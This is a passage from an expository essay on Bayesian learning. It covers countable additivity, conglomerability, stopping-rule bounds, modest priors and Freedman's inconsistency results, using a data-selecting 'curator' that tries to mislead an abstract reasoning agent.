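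A modified series does qualify, in which the free ticket for the mth possible digit pays only 1/m dollars. The agent is still certain to lose something, but it values the loss at zero because, for every positive amount, it is certain that the loss will be smaller. This series still fails against the agent that was deceived by a single one. Half of that agent's prior is countably additive, so it puts a strictly negative value on any series that is sure to lose, and no such series can be mean-convergent for it. The proposed equivalence therefore doesn't hold for every finitely additive prior.

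Freedman's version avoids this difficulty, but it assumes that an agent that accepts each of infinitely many bets must also accept them all together. De Finetti rejected that premise, as we saw with the lottery. Howson adds that theories that derive probabilities from preferences, like Savage's, need a separate continuity assumption to establish countable additivity, and that arguments that justify the rules of probability by their accuracy also appear to need something extra.

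None of this shows that the agent with two coins is irrational. Elga doesn't need more than that, because he claims only that Bayesians who reject countable additivity may permit even extreme humility. But why anyone would want this agent's form of humility is much less clear. A countably additive agent could believe the same story about two coins but expect the opening stretch to last between one and two trillion digits. For the first trillion digits, it would hold exactly the same opinions about H, and it would make the same mistakes if the coins had in fact changed early. It would differ only in being certain that it would eventually discover the truth.

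## An experimenter who chooses when to stop or which number to reveal

Suppose a curator wants the agent to believe a false hypothesis H. The curator has to show every result honestly and in order, and can choose only when to stop, so it waits until the results happen to favour H. This rarely works if the agent's probabilities are countably additive and its likelihoods are correct, so that it knows how probable any string of results is when H is false.

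An agent that starts with a probability of 10 per cent for H gives it odds of 1 to 9. At 90 per cent the odds are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The curator therefore needs a string of results at least 81 times as probable if H is true as if H is false. No stream can begin with two different strings at which this ratio first reaches 81, so if H is true, the probabilities of all such strings add up to at most 1. If H is false, each string is at most 1/81 as probable, so their probabilities add up to at most 1/81. The curator therefore has at most a 1 in 81 chance of ever bringing the agent to 90 per cent for a false hypothesis, however long the curator waits.

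This is an application of an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Write Lₙ for the probability of the first n results if H is true, divided by their probability if H is false. When H is false, Lₙ starts at 1, is never negative and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a process ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c:

P(Lₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

Lₙ behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt. If she had more than a 1 in 81 chance of ever reaching £81, she could plan to stop there and leave with more than £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

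The inequality applies even at the point in the stream where the results are most misleading, so the limit holds for a curator who can see future results before deciding where to stop. It holds whether or not the agent knows the curator's rule, but it does not apply to the curator who withheld tails.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* shows that, whichever hypothesis is true, an experiment does not lower the agent's probability for it on average. So if H is false and the curator does not look ahead, the agent's probability for H when the data stop is at most 10 per cent on average.

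Significance tests offer no such protection if the analyst ignores the stopping rule. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin until the number of heads is two standard deviations from the number expected of a fair coin. This is certain to happen eventually, and a conventional test would then count the result as evidence of bias. Suppose a Bayesian agent sees the same tosses, starting with a 10 per cent probability that the coin is biased and, if it is, a flat prior over its chance of heads. The agent would treat 60 heads in 100 tosses as very slight evidence that the coin is fair, and 5,100 heads in 10,000 as favouring a fair coin by about 11 to 1. The experimenter would need 68 heads in 100, or about 5,210 in 10,000, to make the agent 90 per cent sure that the coin is biased.

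### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian investigator can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. They proved an elementary theorem giving conditions under which this is impossible. If the investigator's probabilities are countably additive, the possible posteriors average to the prior, so they cannot all be higher than it.

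Their main example has an investigator taking repeated measurements with normally distributed errors, and an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but has a different prior. Suppose each measurement is an unknown mean θ plus an error with standard deviation 1, and the investigator's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After n measurements that add up to S, the investigator is at least 99 per cent sure that θ is positive if S/√(n + 1) is at least 2.33. If θ is exactly 0, this ratio is certain to reach 2.33 eventually, although the average waiting time is infinite. The onlooker may therefore have good reason to worry, because an experimenter with unlimited patience could always make the investigator 99 per cent sure that θ is positive when it is 0.

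The investigator gives probability zero to θ being exactly 0, and so does not expect this to happen. An onlooker who gives θ = 0 a probability of 10 per cent thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it will. When "H is false" covers many possibilities, as it does here, the bound from Ville's inequality holds on average over the investigator's prior over them, and may fail for a particular one.

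The theorem also depends on countable additivity. The last part of the 1996 paper illustrates this with an improper prior. The argument for the 1 in 81 limit adds up the probabilities of infinitely many strings, and that step may not be valid if the prior is only finitely additive. Elga's agent with two coins could break a similar limit for this reason.

### Two numbers with no upper limit

A simpler example needs only one observation. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, credit it to Paul Lévy. Somebody picks two positive whole numbers. The agent's prior for each is uniform, as in the lottery with infinitely many tickets, and its probabilities for one stay uniform after it learns the other.

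Suppose the agent learns that the first number is 12. The second number is larger unless it is one of the numbers from 1 to 12. Each of those twelve has probability zero, so by finite additivity their total probability is also zero, and the agent is certain that the second number is larger. The same argument works for any other value. If the agent learns the second number instead, it is certain that the first is larger.

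A curator who has seen both numbers can therefore mislead the agent every time by revealing the larger one. If the numbers are 5 and 12, the curator reveals 12, and the agent becomes certain that the other number is greater than 12.

A countably additive agent is much harder to mislead. Suppose it gives each number a geometric distribution with mean 10, so the probability that a number exceeds k is 0.9ᵏ. After seeing 12, this agent gives a probability of 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, to the other number being larger. It thinks the other number is probably larger only if it sees a 6 or less. If the numbers really follow this distribution and the curator always reveals the larger one, the agent wrongly thinks the other number is probably larger about 22 per cent of the time. It is 90 per cent confident of this falsehood only when both numbers are 1, which happens once in 100 times.

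### Conglomerability

Before it sees anything, the agent with uniform priors can reasonably give probability 1/2 to the second number being larger. But it is already certain that it will raise this probability to 1 once it learns the first number, whatever that number is. Such an agent violates a condition called conglomerability, which de Finetti first examined around 1930.

A partition is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the possible values of the first number. A prior P is conglomerable in a partition if, for every event A,

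inf P(A | h) ≤ P(A) ≤ sup P(A | h),

where h ranges over the members of the partition, and inf and sup are the lowest and highest values that P(A | h) takes or approaches. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) restates this in terms of learning. If every possible observation would leave the probability of A between two values, it should lie between them already.

Let E be the event that the second number is larger. P(E | the first number is k) is 1 for every k, so conglomerability over the first number requires P(E) = 1. But P(E | the second number is k) is 0 for every k, so conglomerability over the second number requires P(E) = 0. No prior can satisfy both requirements, and a prior with P(E) = 1/2 satisfies neither.

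A bookmaker can guarantee that this agent loses money. At the start, the agent thinks 50 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if E is true, so it sells one to the bookmaker. After learning the first number, it thinks £1 is fair, so it buys the ticket back and has lost 50 pence. Stewart and Nielsen (2021) set out the argument in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* using called-off bets, in which the bookmaker refunds the price unless a particular observation occurs. De Finetti's objection to infinite collections of bets is less persuasive here because, although the agent needs a price for each possible first number, only one of the conditional bets goes ahead.

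The agent would also pay to avoid evidence. Suppose it knows that after it sees the first number, somebody will offer it a bet that wins £1 if E is true and loses £3 if E is false. It currently values this bet at minus £1, but it knows it will accept. It should therefore be willing to pay up to £1 not to see the number. Goldstein's *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (2001) considers the value of such paradoxical data. It develops a geometric treatment of an example that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed in 1996, and offers this treatment as a resolution of the paradox.

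### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

The usual formula does not determine what the agent should believe after learning that the first number is 12, because it divides by the prior probability of that observation, which is zero. Schervish and colleagues treat conditional probabilities as opinions that the agent must specify separately. Under their principle of conditional coherence, the agent's probabilities given any possible event B must form a finitely additive probability Q. Conditioning Q on a further event A, compatible with B, must give the same result as conditioning the original prior on A and B together. Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that every finitely additive prior can have conditional probabilities of this kind. In Lévy's example, each single pair of numbers also has probability zero given any infinite set of pairs.

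Andrei Kolmogorov's standard theory defines conditional probability relative to a whole family of possible observations. Countably additive priors are then conglomerable in general, but what the agent should believe can depend on the family. Suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere on a globe. If the agent learns the point's latitude and the point is on the equator, every part of the equator is equally likely. If the agent instead learns which meridian the point is on, places near the equator are more likely than places near the poles. But we could rotate the globe to swap the equator with a full circle through the poles. Stewart and Nielsen consider this puzzle, the Borel paradox, a drawback of Kolmogorov's theory.

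### How far an experiment is certain to move the agent

Every finitely additive prior is a weighted average of a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part, which has no countably additive component and whose weight we call β. Schervish and colleagues proved that no experiment with countably many possible results is guaranteed to raise the agent's probability for a hypothesis by more than β. The probabilities of those results add up to at least 1 − β, and the average of the agent's posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, can fall short of its prior by at most the amount missing from 1.

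They also proved that, under mild conditions, some experiment is certain to raise the probability of some hypothesis by as close to β as we like. If an agent's prior is 99 per cent countably additive, an experiment can therefore be certain to raise the agent's probability for some hypothesis by almost one percentage point, but never by more than one. If the prior is purely finitely additive, a single observation can be certain to raise the probability of some hypothesis from near 0 to near 1.

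### Improper priors in statistics

Statisticians often use improper priors, which spread probability evenly over an infinite range, so their total is infinite. One way to interpret such a prior is as a finitely additive prior that gives every bounded range probability zero.

Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a mean being exactly 0 and spreads the other half over all the alternatives. It makes one measurement, with a standard error of 1, and gets 3. If its prior for the alternatives is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the odds are now about 6.7 to 1 against the mean being 0. With a standard deviation of 1,000, they are about 11 to 1 in favour, and with a standard deviation of a million, about 11,000 to 1 in favour. With a uniform prior over the whole line, the agent becomes certain that the mean is exactly 0 whatever the measurement, even if the experimenter does not choose when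 to stop.

Mervyn Stone published a stranger example in 1970. The four faces of a die stand for two particles and their antiparticles. Somebody rolls the die repeatedly and records the results, but whenever a particle and its own antiparticle are next to each other in the record, both are erased. The agent sees the record after one final roll and has to say whether that roll caused an erasure. Before the roll, the probability of an erasure is 1/4, since only one face can cancel the last symbol, or 0 if the record is blank. A final record that isn't blank could have come from four earlier records, one that was a symbol shorter, with no erasure, and three that were a symbol longer, with an erasure. Each needed one particular face on the final roll, so an agent with a uniform prior over the infinitely many earlier records considers the four equally likely and gives an erasure probability 3/4.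 If the final record is blank, the probability is 1. The agent therefore always gives a probability of at least 3/4 to an event that happens at most a quarter of the time, even though nobody has selected the data.

Forecasting rules can have the same defect. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) mentions a rule associated with the statistician Bruce Hill. Under this rule, the next observation is equally likely to fall in each gap between earlier observations, below the smallest, or above the largest. The rule is consistent with finite additivity but can fail to be conglomerable.

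### Taking the infinite limit last

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought these examples were mistakes. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter, he argues that one should do the arithmetic for a finite problem before letting its size grow without limit.

Suppose both numbers are equally likely to be anything from 1 to N. Given that the first is i, the second is larger with probability (N − i)/N. If N is 1,000, this is 98.8 per cent when i is 12 and zero when i is 1,000, and it averages just under one half over all values of i. As N grows, the probability approaches 1 if i stays fixed, but 0 if i stays a fixed distance below N. The infinite version also discards the relative size of the two ranges, which affects the answer. If the second number's range is twice the first's, the probability that the second is larger approaches 3/4, not 1/2, as both ranges grow.

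Jaynes makes a similar criticism of the die example. The figure of 1/4 follows from assuming that all sequences of rolls are equally probable, and 3/4 from assuming that all records are. These assumptions are very different because, after 40 rolls, about 10¹⁴ sequences lead to any particular record of 20 symbols, but only one leads to any particular record of 40 symbols.

His analysis explains why the curator with two numbers is so successful. An agent might adopt the infinite uniform prior as a convenient substitute for a large finite range. The approximation is good for small numbers but poor for large ones, and the curator always reveals the larger of the two numbers. If the range is 1 to 1,000, that number is above 500 three quarters of the time. The criticism is weaker against someone who sincerely holds the infinite prior, as de Finetti thought a rational person could, because that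 prior breaks no rule that person accepts.

### Whether rationality requires conglomerability

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes almost a century of controversy over this question and mentions cases where a theory needs conglomerability to make coherent inferences over time. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) argues that we should not rule out failures of conglomerability in advance. It compares Peter Williams's theory of conditional probability, which follows de Finetti in not requiring conglomerability, with Peter Walley's, which requires it.

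A prior is conglomerable in every countable partition exactly when it is countably additive, so opponents of countable additivity have to accept some failures. Kenny Easwaran offered them a different argument in 2013. He proposed that no agent's probabilities should be lower, for every member of a partition, than those of some other possible agent. The infinite lottery breaks this rule, since an agent that gives every ticket zero falls below one that gives the tickets 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But Stewart and Nielsen proved that, in any partition whose members all have positive probability, Easwaran's condition is equivalent to the law of total probability,

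P(A) = Σ P(A | h) P(h),

and strictly stronger than conglomerability. They conclude that it should have little force for people who already accept failures of conglomerability.

They also question why anyone should require conglomerability only in countable partitions. On Dubins's theory of conditional probability, even countably additive priors violate conglomerability in some uncountable partition. Ruling this out would require forbidding ordinary uniform distributions on an interval or adopting Kolmogorov's theory along with its paradoxes. This matters less for an agent that receives finite strings of digits, because there are only countably many such strings, so countable additivity is enough to prevent foregone conclusions.

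Bartha accepts that countable additivity is less fundamental than the other axioms, but thinks we can identify the exceptional cases and isolate them so that they do not threaten its use in the philosophy of science. An agent that follows this advice would have to keep priors that violate countable additivity out of any problem in which a curator might choose what it sees.

### When the agent knows the curator's rule

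If the agent knows that the curator always reveals the larger number, it avoids the false conclusion even with uniform priors. It then learns that the larger number is 12. Only 23 pairs fit this evidence, and the hidden number is at most 12 in all of them.

An agent can suspect that the curator always reveals the larger number and still become certain that the hidden number is larger. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to that rule and 1/2 to the curator always revealing the first number. It then sees the number 12. Only 23 cases fit the larger-number rule, while infinitely many fit the first-number rule. If each single case again has probability zero given this infinite set, the 23 cases together also have probability zero. The agent becomes certain that the curator is not choosing the larger number, and therefore that the hidden number is larger. This happens whatever number it sees, even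 if it began 99 per cent sure that the curator was choosing the larger one.

The agent with the geometric prior responds sensibly to the same suspicion. After seeing 12, it raises its probability for the larger-number rule from 50 to about 58 per cent and gives the hidden number only a 12 per cent chance of being larger.

Knowing the curator's rule does not help the agent if the curator is harmless. Suppose the agent knows that the curator always reveals the first number. With uniform priors, the agent still goes from probability 1/2 to certainty that the second number is larger, so by its own initial opinion it has an even chance of becoming certain of a falsehood. It already knows how the evidence reaches it, so it can avoid the error only by changing its prior or its conditional probabilities.

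## Priors designed to admit that learning may fail

An agent might try to protect itself by choosing a prior that allows for failure. In this debate, a prior is called modest about a hypothesis if it gives positive probability to its own failure set. By the convergence theorem, no countably additive prior is modest about any identifiable hypothesis.

Elga's agent with two coins is modest about one hypothesis, but Cisewski and colleagues object that it is not modest about others. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never asked for modesty to be required. They compare his complaint with de Finetti's about the infinite lottery, because both men object only to a theory that forbids a reasonable opinion. On this reading, Belot needs only one rational prior that gives positive probability to a comeagre failure set, and Elga's agent has such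 a prior.

Nielsen and Stewart then set a harder target, now known as reasonable modesty. A prior is reasonably modest if it gives positive probability to every one of its failure sets that is comeagre (topologically large). They admit that someone still has to explain when an agent's confidence should follow topological size. For an agent facing a curator, it also matters in practice whether the agent's confidence in a falsehood falls while the data are misleading it.

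Giving up countable additivity does not guarantee modesty, as shown by the finitely additive agent that Khan and colleagues constructed. They built it to refute half of Nielsen's theorem about almost uniform convergence. His two conditions, the approximation property and countable additivity on conditional hitting times, are necessary for such convergence but not sufficient. He also claimed that they guarantee almost sure convergence in general, but that is now an open question. Khan and colleagues found another gap in his proof that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors converge almost uniformly, but they proved that result a different way.

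### Mixing an ordinary prior with a modest one

Nielsen and Stewart's first construction starts from a finitely additive prior U that gives every event probability 0 or 1, and gives 1 to every comeagre set. This is consistent because any finite number of comeagre sets overlap in another comeagre set. The axiom of choice settles the probabilities of the remaining sets. They then mix U with an ordinary countably additive prior P₁:

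P = yP₁ + (1 − y)U,

where y is between 0 and 1. Every comeagre failure set has probability at least 1 − y under P, so the mixture is reasonably modest.

Gong and colleagues show in their Result 2 that this achieves little. Let P₁ be the flat prior on a coin's bias, let y be 0.9, and let H be the hypothesis that the frequency of ones is maximally chaotic, meaning that it keeps returning ever closer to both 0 and 1. The flat prior gives H probability 0, because under that prior the frequency converges with probability 1. The streams in H form a comeagre set, so U gives H probability 1. The agent therefore starts with a probability of 0.1 for H.

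U also gives every finite string probability 0 or 1. For each length, exactly one string has probability 1, and these strings are the beginnings of a single stream, s. Under U, the first million digits match s with probability 1, but the whole stream is s with probability 0, because a single stream is a meagre set. As in the infinite lottery, the data are certain to leave s at some digit, but the probability that they leave at any particular digit is 0.

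Suppose s begins 0110100110. The flat prior gives those ten digits probability 1/2772, so if the agent sees them, its probability for H rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2772) ≈ 0.997.

If the eleventh digit then differs from that of s, only the flat prior remains in the mixture, because U gave the new string probability zero. The probability of H drops from 0.997 to 0. If the curator had started with a 1 instead of a 0, the probability of H would have dropped to 0 immediately.

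These jumps don't depend on how chaotic the digits look, because we can choose U to make s any stream, including an endless run of zeros.

Once the data depart from s, the agent's probabilities are the same as those given by the flat prior. The curator can then show a 1, two 0s, nine 1s, forty-eight 0s and so on, making the kth run k times as long as all the earlier digits together. Ones make up 83 per cent of the first 12 digits, 17 per cent of the first 60 and 86 per cent of the first 360, and this share keeps swinging more widely. H is true, but the agent gives it probability zero for ever. The same happens on every stream in H except possibly s, so the failure set is comeagre and has prior probability 0.1. It consists entirely of deceptive streams, the worst of the five grades of failure.

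Gong and colleagues conclude that the admitted chance of deception does not affect the agent's decisions. In the long run, the agent makes the same choices as one that never admitted that chance. They also point out that, before seeing any data, the agent is certain its opinions will eventually become immodest and stay so.

The modest agent's doubt can affect decisions it makes before the data depart from s. At the start, it would pay up to 10 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the frequency is maximally chaotic, whereas the agent with the flat prior would pay nothing. But if the first digit differs from that of s, the modest agent will give the ticket away, even if the curator is about to make H true.

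### Certain of chaos from the start

The second construction avoids the odd way U singles out one stream, which one might suspect of causing this failure. Nielsen and Stewart prove that we can keep the probabilities an ordinary prior gives to finite strings and extend them to a finitely additive prior that gives every comeagre set probability 1.

Suppose the ordinary prior is the one for a fair coin. The new agent forecasts every digit exactly as before. It is more than 99.9 per cent sure that ones will make up between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent of the first million digits, and even surer about the first billion. But because H is comeagre, the agent is also certain that the proportion will one day exceed 99 per cent, later fall below 1 per cent, and keep swinging between these extremes for ever. Whichever digit we name, it expects every swing to come later.

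Gong and colleagues' Result 1 shows that no data can lower a probability of 1, so data from a fair coin are enough to deceive this agent about H. Gong and colleagues ask why Nielsen and Stewart should consider this deception harmless, and guess that Nielsen and Stewart can answer only that the streams on which it happens form a meagre set.

Gong and colleagues did not know when a prior of this kind gives positive probability to a deceptive failure set. If it gives every finite string positive probability, the answer is never. In fact, it gives all its failure sets probability zero:

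1. Every identifiable hypothesis differs from some open set of streams only by a meagre set. (This is a standard theorem about Borel sets.)
2. The agent gives meagre sets probability zero, so its posterior for the hypothesis always equals its posterior for the open set.
3. If the stream is in the open set, some finite string proves it, and the posterior becomes 1. If the stream is in the interior of the complement, some finite string proves that, and the posterior becomes 0.
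4. The remaining streams lie on the boundary of the open set, which is nowhere dense.

The agent therefore converges to the truth on a comeagre set of streams, to which it assigns probability 1. It is not modest about anything in the technical sense. It meets the standard of reasonable modesty only because the standard applies to comeagre failure sets, and it has none.

Gong and colleagues also consider a mixture of the ordinary prior P₁, with weight y, and this second prior. The agent is then no longer certain of H before it sees any data. Its probability for H is 1 − y, or 0.1 in the example. But both parts give every finite string the same probability, so

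P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 − y

after any data whatever. The agent is modest about H, since it is sure never to converge to the truth, but it cannot learn anything about H. A chaotic stream and an honest coin leave it with the same 10 per cent.

### A set of priors

In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) keeps countable additivity but gives up the assumption that an agent has a single prior. An imprecise agent has a set of priors and conditions each on the data. The agent is confident of a hypothesis only if every member of the set gives that hypothesis a probability above one half.

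Weatherson thinks a good agent should be both modest and open-minded, but he accepts Belot's proof that no single countably additive prior can be both about Belot's problem. He denies that modesty itself is incoherent. For example, someone who will see one of three fair coin tosses, and must then say whether most of the three are heads, should expect to be right only three quarters of the time.

His main example is the hypothesis that a stream is periodic, repeating one block from its first digit. One set of priors for this hypothesis contains every equal mixture of the fair-coin prior and a prior that puts all its probability on periodic streams and some on each of them. Under every mixture in the set, the probability of periodicity starts at 1/2. After one digit, it ranges across the set from just above 0 to just below 2/3, and after ten digits from just above 0 to just below 1024/1025,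 whatever the digits were.

If the stream is all zeros, every member eventually becomes confident that it is periodic. But at any time at least one member is not yet confident, so the agent never becomes confident. Weatherson says such an agent is open-minded but does not respond to evidence, and he wants an agent that is open-minded and also responds to evidence.

He judges the set as a whole, just as a parliament can have powers that no single member should have. Each member assigns probability one to its own success, but the agent succeeds only if, from some digit on, all the members' probabilities are on the right side of one half.

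To get an agent that is modest in this sense and also responds to evidence, he builds a second set of priors. Every prior in the set gives half its weight to the same open-minded prior, Q, an equal mixture of a fair coin and a list of periodic streams. The other half goes to hostile streams, which break the pattern whenever Q starts to favor a periodic stream, so that Q's forecasts keep shifting. The priors in the set differ only in how they divide this half among the hostile streams. The agent fails on every hostile stream, so it gives itself at least an even chance of failing.

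One hostile stream begins 0101101011. We can calculate the range of probabilities that the members give to periodicity as the digits arrive:

| Digits seen | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 01011 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0101101011 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |

The highest figure always comes from Q. An agent with the single prior Q would lean towards periodicity after four digits, against it after five and towards it again after ten. The imprecise agent never becomes confident that the stream is periodic, but it repeatedly returns to a state in which at least one of its priors favours periodicity. Under one common rule for such agents, it buys a bet only if the price is good under every prior in its set. After four digits, it would therefore pay at most 3 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the stream is periodic, whereas the agent with prior Q would pay up to 53 pence. This caution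 limits how much a curator can win from it.

A different stream removes the protection very quickly. In the hostile streams, no block ever begins a third repetition, so as soon as a block in the data does, every member of the set rules out all the hostile streams. Three zeros are enough for this to happen. The set then collapses to Q, and the agent assigns a precise probability of about 0.73 to periodicity and zero to its own failure. The curator can now apply Belot's procedure to Q.

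Weatherson acknowledges that his agent becomes confident of periodicity only after becoming certain that it will succeed. He sketches a more complicated set that would keep some doubt for longer, but does not work it out in full. He also grants that nobody could rationally hold the opinions in his example, in which the agent never takes seriously the possibility that the coin has a bias other than one half. He offers the example as a proof that modesty and open-mindedness are consistent, which does not require the opinions to be reasonable.

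### Very long finite sequences

In his earlier reply to Belot, Huttegger removed distinctions that no one could draw from finite data. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* instead adds structure. It uses nonstandard analysis, a theory that Abraham Robinson made rigorous in the 1960s. The theory includes unlimited whole numbers, which are greater than every ordinary whole number, and infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than every ordinary positive number but need not be zero.

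Edward Nelson based a version of probability theory on these numbers. The agent watches ν digits, where ν is unlimited. The sequence has a last digit, and one can calculate its probability as if it were finite. Every sequence has a positive probability, though it may be infinitesimal.

In ordinary mathematics, a sequence of numbers converges exactly when, for any given size, it makes only finitely many moves of at least that size. In Nelson's theory, these are two different properties:

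- A posterior converges to the truth if it is infinitesimally close to the truth at every unlimited stage.
- A posterior has limited fluctuation if it does not make an unlimited number of noticeable moves.

Huttegger proves that an agent always expects limited fluctuation, except with infinitesimal probability. It expects convergence if and only if it thinks the data after the limited stages will add nothing noticeable to its knowledge of the hypothesis. Otherwise, it assigns a positive, non-infinitesimal probability to failing to converge.

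His example is the hypothesis that the last of ν fair coin tosses is a one. The agent's probability stays at 1/2 until the last toss and then jumps to 0 or 1. Its fluctuation is limited because it moves only once, but it is far from the truth at the unlimited stages before the last, as the agent knew in advance. By contrast, Huttegger thinks an agent may reasonably expect limited data to show whether the frequency of ones settles at one half.

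A learner in this model can be modest but doesn't have to be, and the model may not help with the problem that worried Belot. The open-minded agent in that problem had a prior that mixed a fair coin equally with a list of eventually periodic sequences. By the ordinary convergence theorem, the probability that its posterior will ever be wrong by more than a given margin after digit n shrinks to zero as n grows. In the nonstandard model, this probability should therefore be infinitesimal for every unlimited n, which leaves the agent as sure of success as before. To become modest, it needs a prior on which something important happens only beyond every limited stage.

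Even then, the agent's doubt may not change with what it sees. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.99 to all ν digits being the same, and 0.01 to all but the last being the same, with the last decided by a fair coin toss. It spreads an infinitesimal amount over the other sequences. After a million ones, it gives probability 0.995 to the last digit being a one. If a curator has arranged for the last digit to be a zero, the agent will still give 0.995 to a one until it sees that digit.

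### Doubt that responds to the data

The proposals differ in how much doubt they allow at the start, but in none of these examples does the doubt reliably grow when the agent needs it:

| Prior | Doubt at the start | While a stream misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior mixed with U | 10% for chaotic frequencies | Drops to zero once the data leave s |
| Ordinary forecasts, certain of comeagre sets | None about chaotic frequencies | Stays at zero |
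| Mixture of ordinary prior and the one above | 10% for chaotic frequencies | Stays at 10% |
| Weatherson's second set | At least 50% for failure | Drops to zero before the agent becomes confident of periodicity |
| Nonstandard example | 0.5% for a last digit that differs from the rest | Stays at 0.5% |

An agent can do better by suspecting a particular kind of curator. Suppose it gives 99 per cent of its prior to an honest coin, with a flat prior on the bias, and 1 per cent to a curator who likes long runs. This curator's first digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. After n digits, the curator switches between ones and zeros with probability 1/(n + 1).

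When the sequence has length n, the curator's current run continues at least until length m with probability n/m. A new run therefore has about a one in a hundred chance of continuing until the sequence is a hundred times as long, however long the sequence already is. This will happen infinitely often, for both ones and zeros, and the same is true of any other multiple, so with this curator the frequency is maximally chaotic with probability 1. The agent's prior is countably additive, yet it gives H a probability of 1 per cent, and the agent can learn whether H is true.

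Now the real curator shows the stream with runs of 1, 2, 9 and 48 digits. The first 12 digits have probability 1/72 if the curator likes long runs, and 1/858 if the coin is honest, so the agent's probability for the curator rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. For the first 60 digits, the corresponding probabilities are 1/4,320 and about 1 in 4.6 trillion. The agent now gives odds of about 10 million to 1 that there is a curator and that the frequency will never settle. It would reach the same conclusion if the curator swapped all the ones and zeros. If the digits came from a fair coin instead, 50 tosses would almost always reduce the agent's probability for the curator to less than one in a million.

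This agent is immodest about H by the technical definition, since it assigns its failure set probability zero. But its confidence that the frequency will settle falls from 99 per cent to almost nothing within 60 digits, whereas the modest agent with a 10 per cent doubt either loses that doubt or keeps it unchanged.

The suspicion is useful because it gives some finite strings a higher probability than the honest coin does, so observing those strings is evidence for it. An agent's statement that it may fail to converge is useless if the agent doesn't specify what it would expect to see if it were failing. A suspicion about a curator is equally useless if it makes no distinctive predictions, as with the suspicion that somebody is imitating an honest coin.

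A curator who knows this agent's prior can still deceive it by making the frequency maximally chaotic while interrupting the long runs of one digit with an occasional different digit. If these interruptions become rarer slowly enough, the honest-coin hypothesis predicts the digits better in the long run, because the curator the agent suspects would very rarely change digits so late in the sequence. The agent's suspicion then shrinks towards zero, and it becomes certain that the frequency will settle.

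## A prior that excludes nothing and still settles on the wrong answer

The agent that suspected a curator of liking long runs learned the truth because its prior gave that kind of curator some probability. A prior that gives some probability to every possibility is safer still when no one selects which rolls the agent sees. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proved that if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior concentrates around the true chances exactly when they lie in the support of the prior. The true chances lie in the support if every neighbourhood of them, however small, has positive prior probability. An agent whose prior has full support will therefore learn the chances of any die from unselected rolls.

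Freedman also proved that this fails if an observation can take infinitely many values. Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, reports the number of tosses, and keeps repeating this. The agent does not know that a coin is involved and tries to learn the probability of each whole number. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe a case in which the coin's bias is 1/4 and every neighbourhood of the true distribution has positive prior probability, yet the agent becomes certain of the distribution for a coin of bias 3/4. According to Freedman's theorem, for any false distribution there is such a prior that makes the agent certain of it, provided that the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many values.

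### How the false distribution wins

We can build a simple prior that fails in this way. Call a distribution capped if it has a largest possible value. Capped distributions whose probabilities are all fractions can approximate any distribution as closely as we like, and there are only countably many of them. The agent divides its prior as follows:

1. It gives half to the false distribution, the one for a coin of bias 3/4.
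2. It spreads the other half over all the capped distributions on the list. Those with largest value k get a total share proportional to e^(−2ᵏ), which shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

This prior has full support, because every neighbourhood of every distribution contains some of the capped ones. But each new record value rules out all the distributions with a lower cap. The largest of the first ten reports is typically about 9. The remaining capped distributions then have a total prior probability of about 3e^(−512), and each gives the data a probability of at most 1. The false distribution typically gives ten reports a probability of about e^(−44), so the odds in its favour are more than e^460 to 1.

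More data make this worse. After n reports, the largest value is around 3.5 ln n, so the exponent 2ᵏ for the surviving distributions grows roughly as n^2.4, while the logarithm of the probability that the false distribution gives to the data falls only in proportion to n. The true distribution would have beaten the false one by an average of 2.2 nats per report, or a factor of nine, but the prior contains only capped versions of it, and the data eventually rule out each one.

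Freedman explains that finite data carry information about only finitely many values, while the agent has to draw conclusions about all of them. If its prior strongly favors certain probabilities for very large values (the tail), its conclusions can be disastrously wrong. Here the agent is certain that either the false distribution is correct or there is a largest possible value. It therefore gives the true distribution probability zero, so Doob's theorem for hidden quantities does not cover that distribution.

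In 1965, Freedman showed that such failures are typical in the topological sense. As Diaconis and Freedman report the result, the posterior finds the truth only for a meagre set of pairs of a true distribution and a prior. If two players took turns narrowing down the pair, as in the Banach–Mazur game, the second player could always force a failure. People do not choose priors this way, so the result does not show that failure is likely in practice. However, we can approximate any prior as closely as we like by one that finds the truth whatever it is, so two priors can be almost indistinguishable even though only one of them works.

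### Priors that find the truth

Freedman's remedy was a family of priors called tail-free. The simplest of them works like breaking a stick of length 1. We break off a random share of the stick as the probability of the value 1, then a random share of what remains as the probability of 2, and so on. The shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

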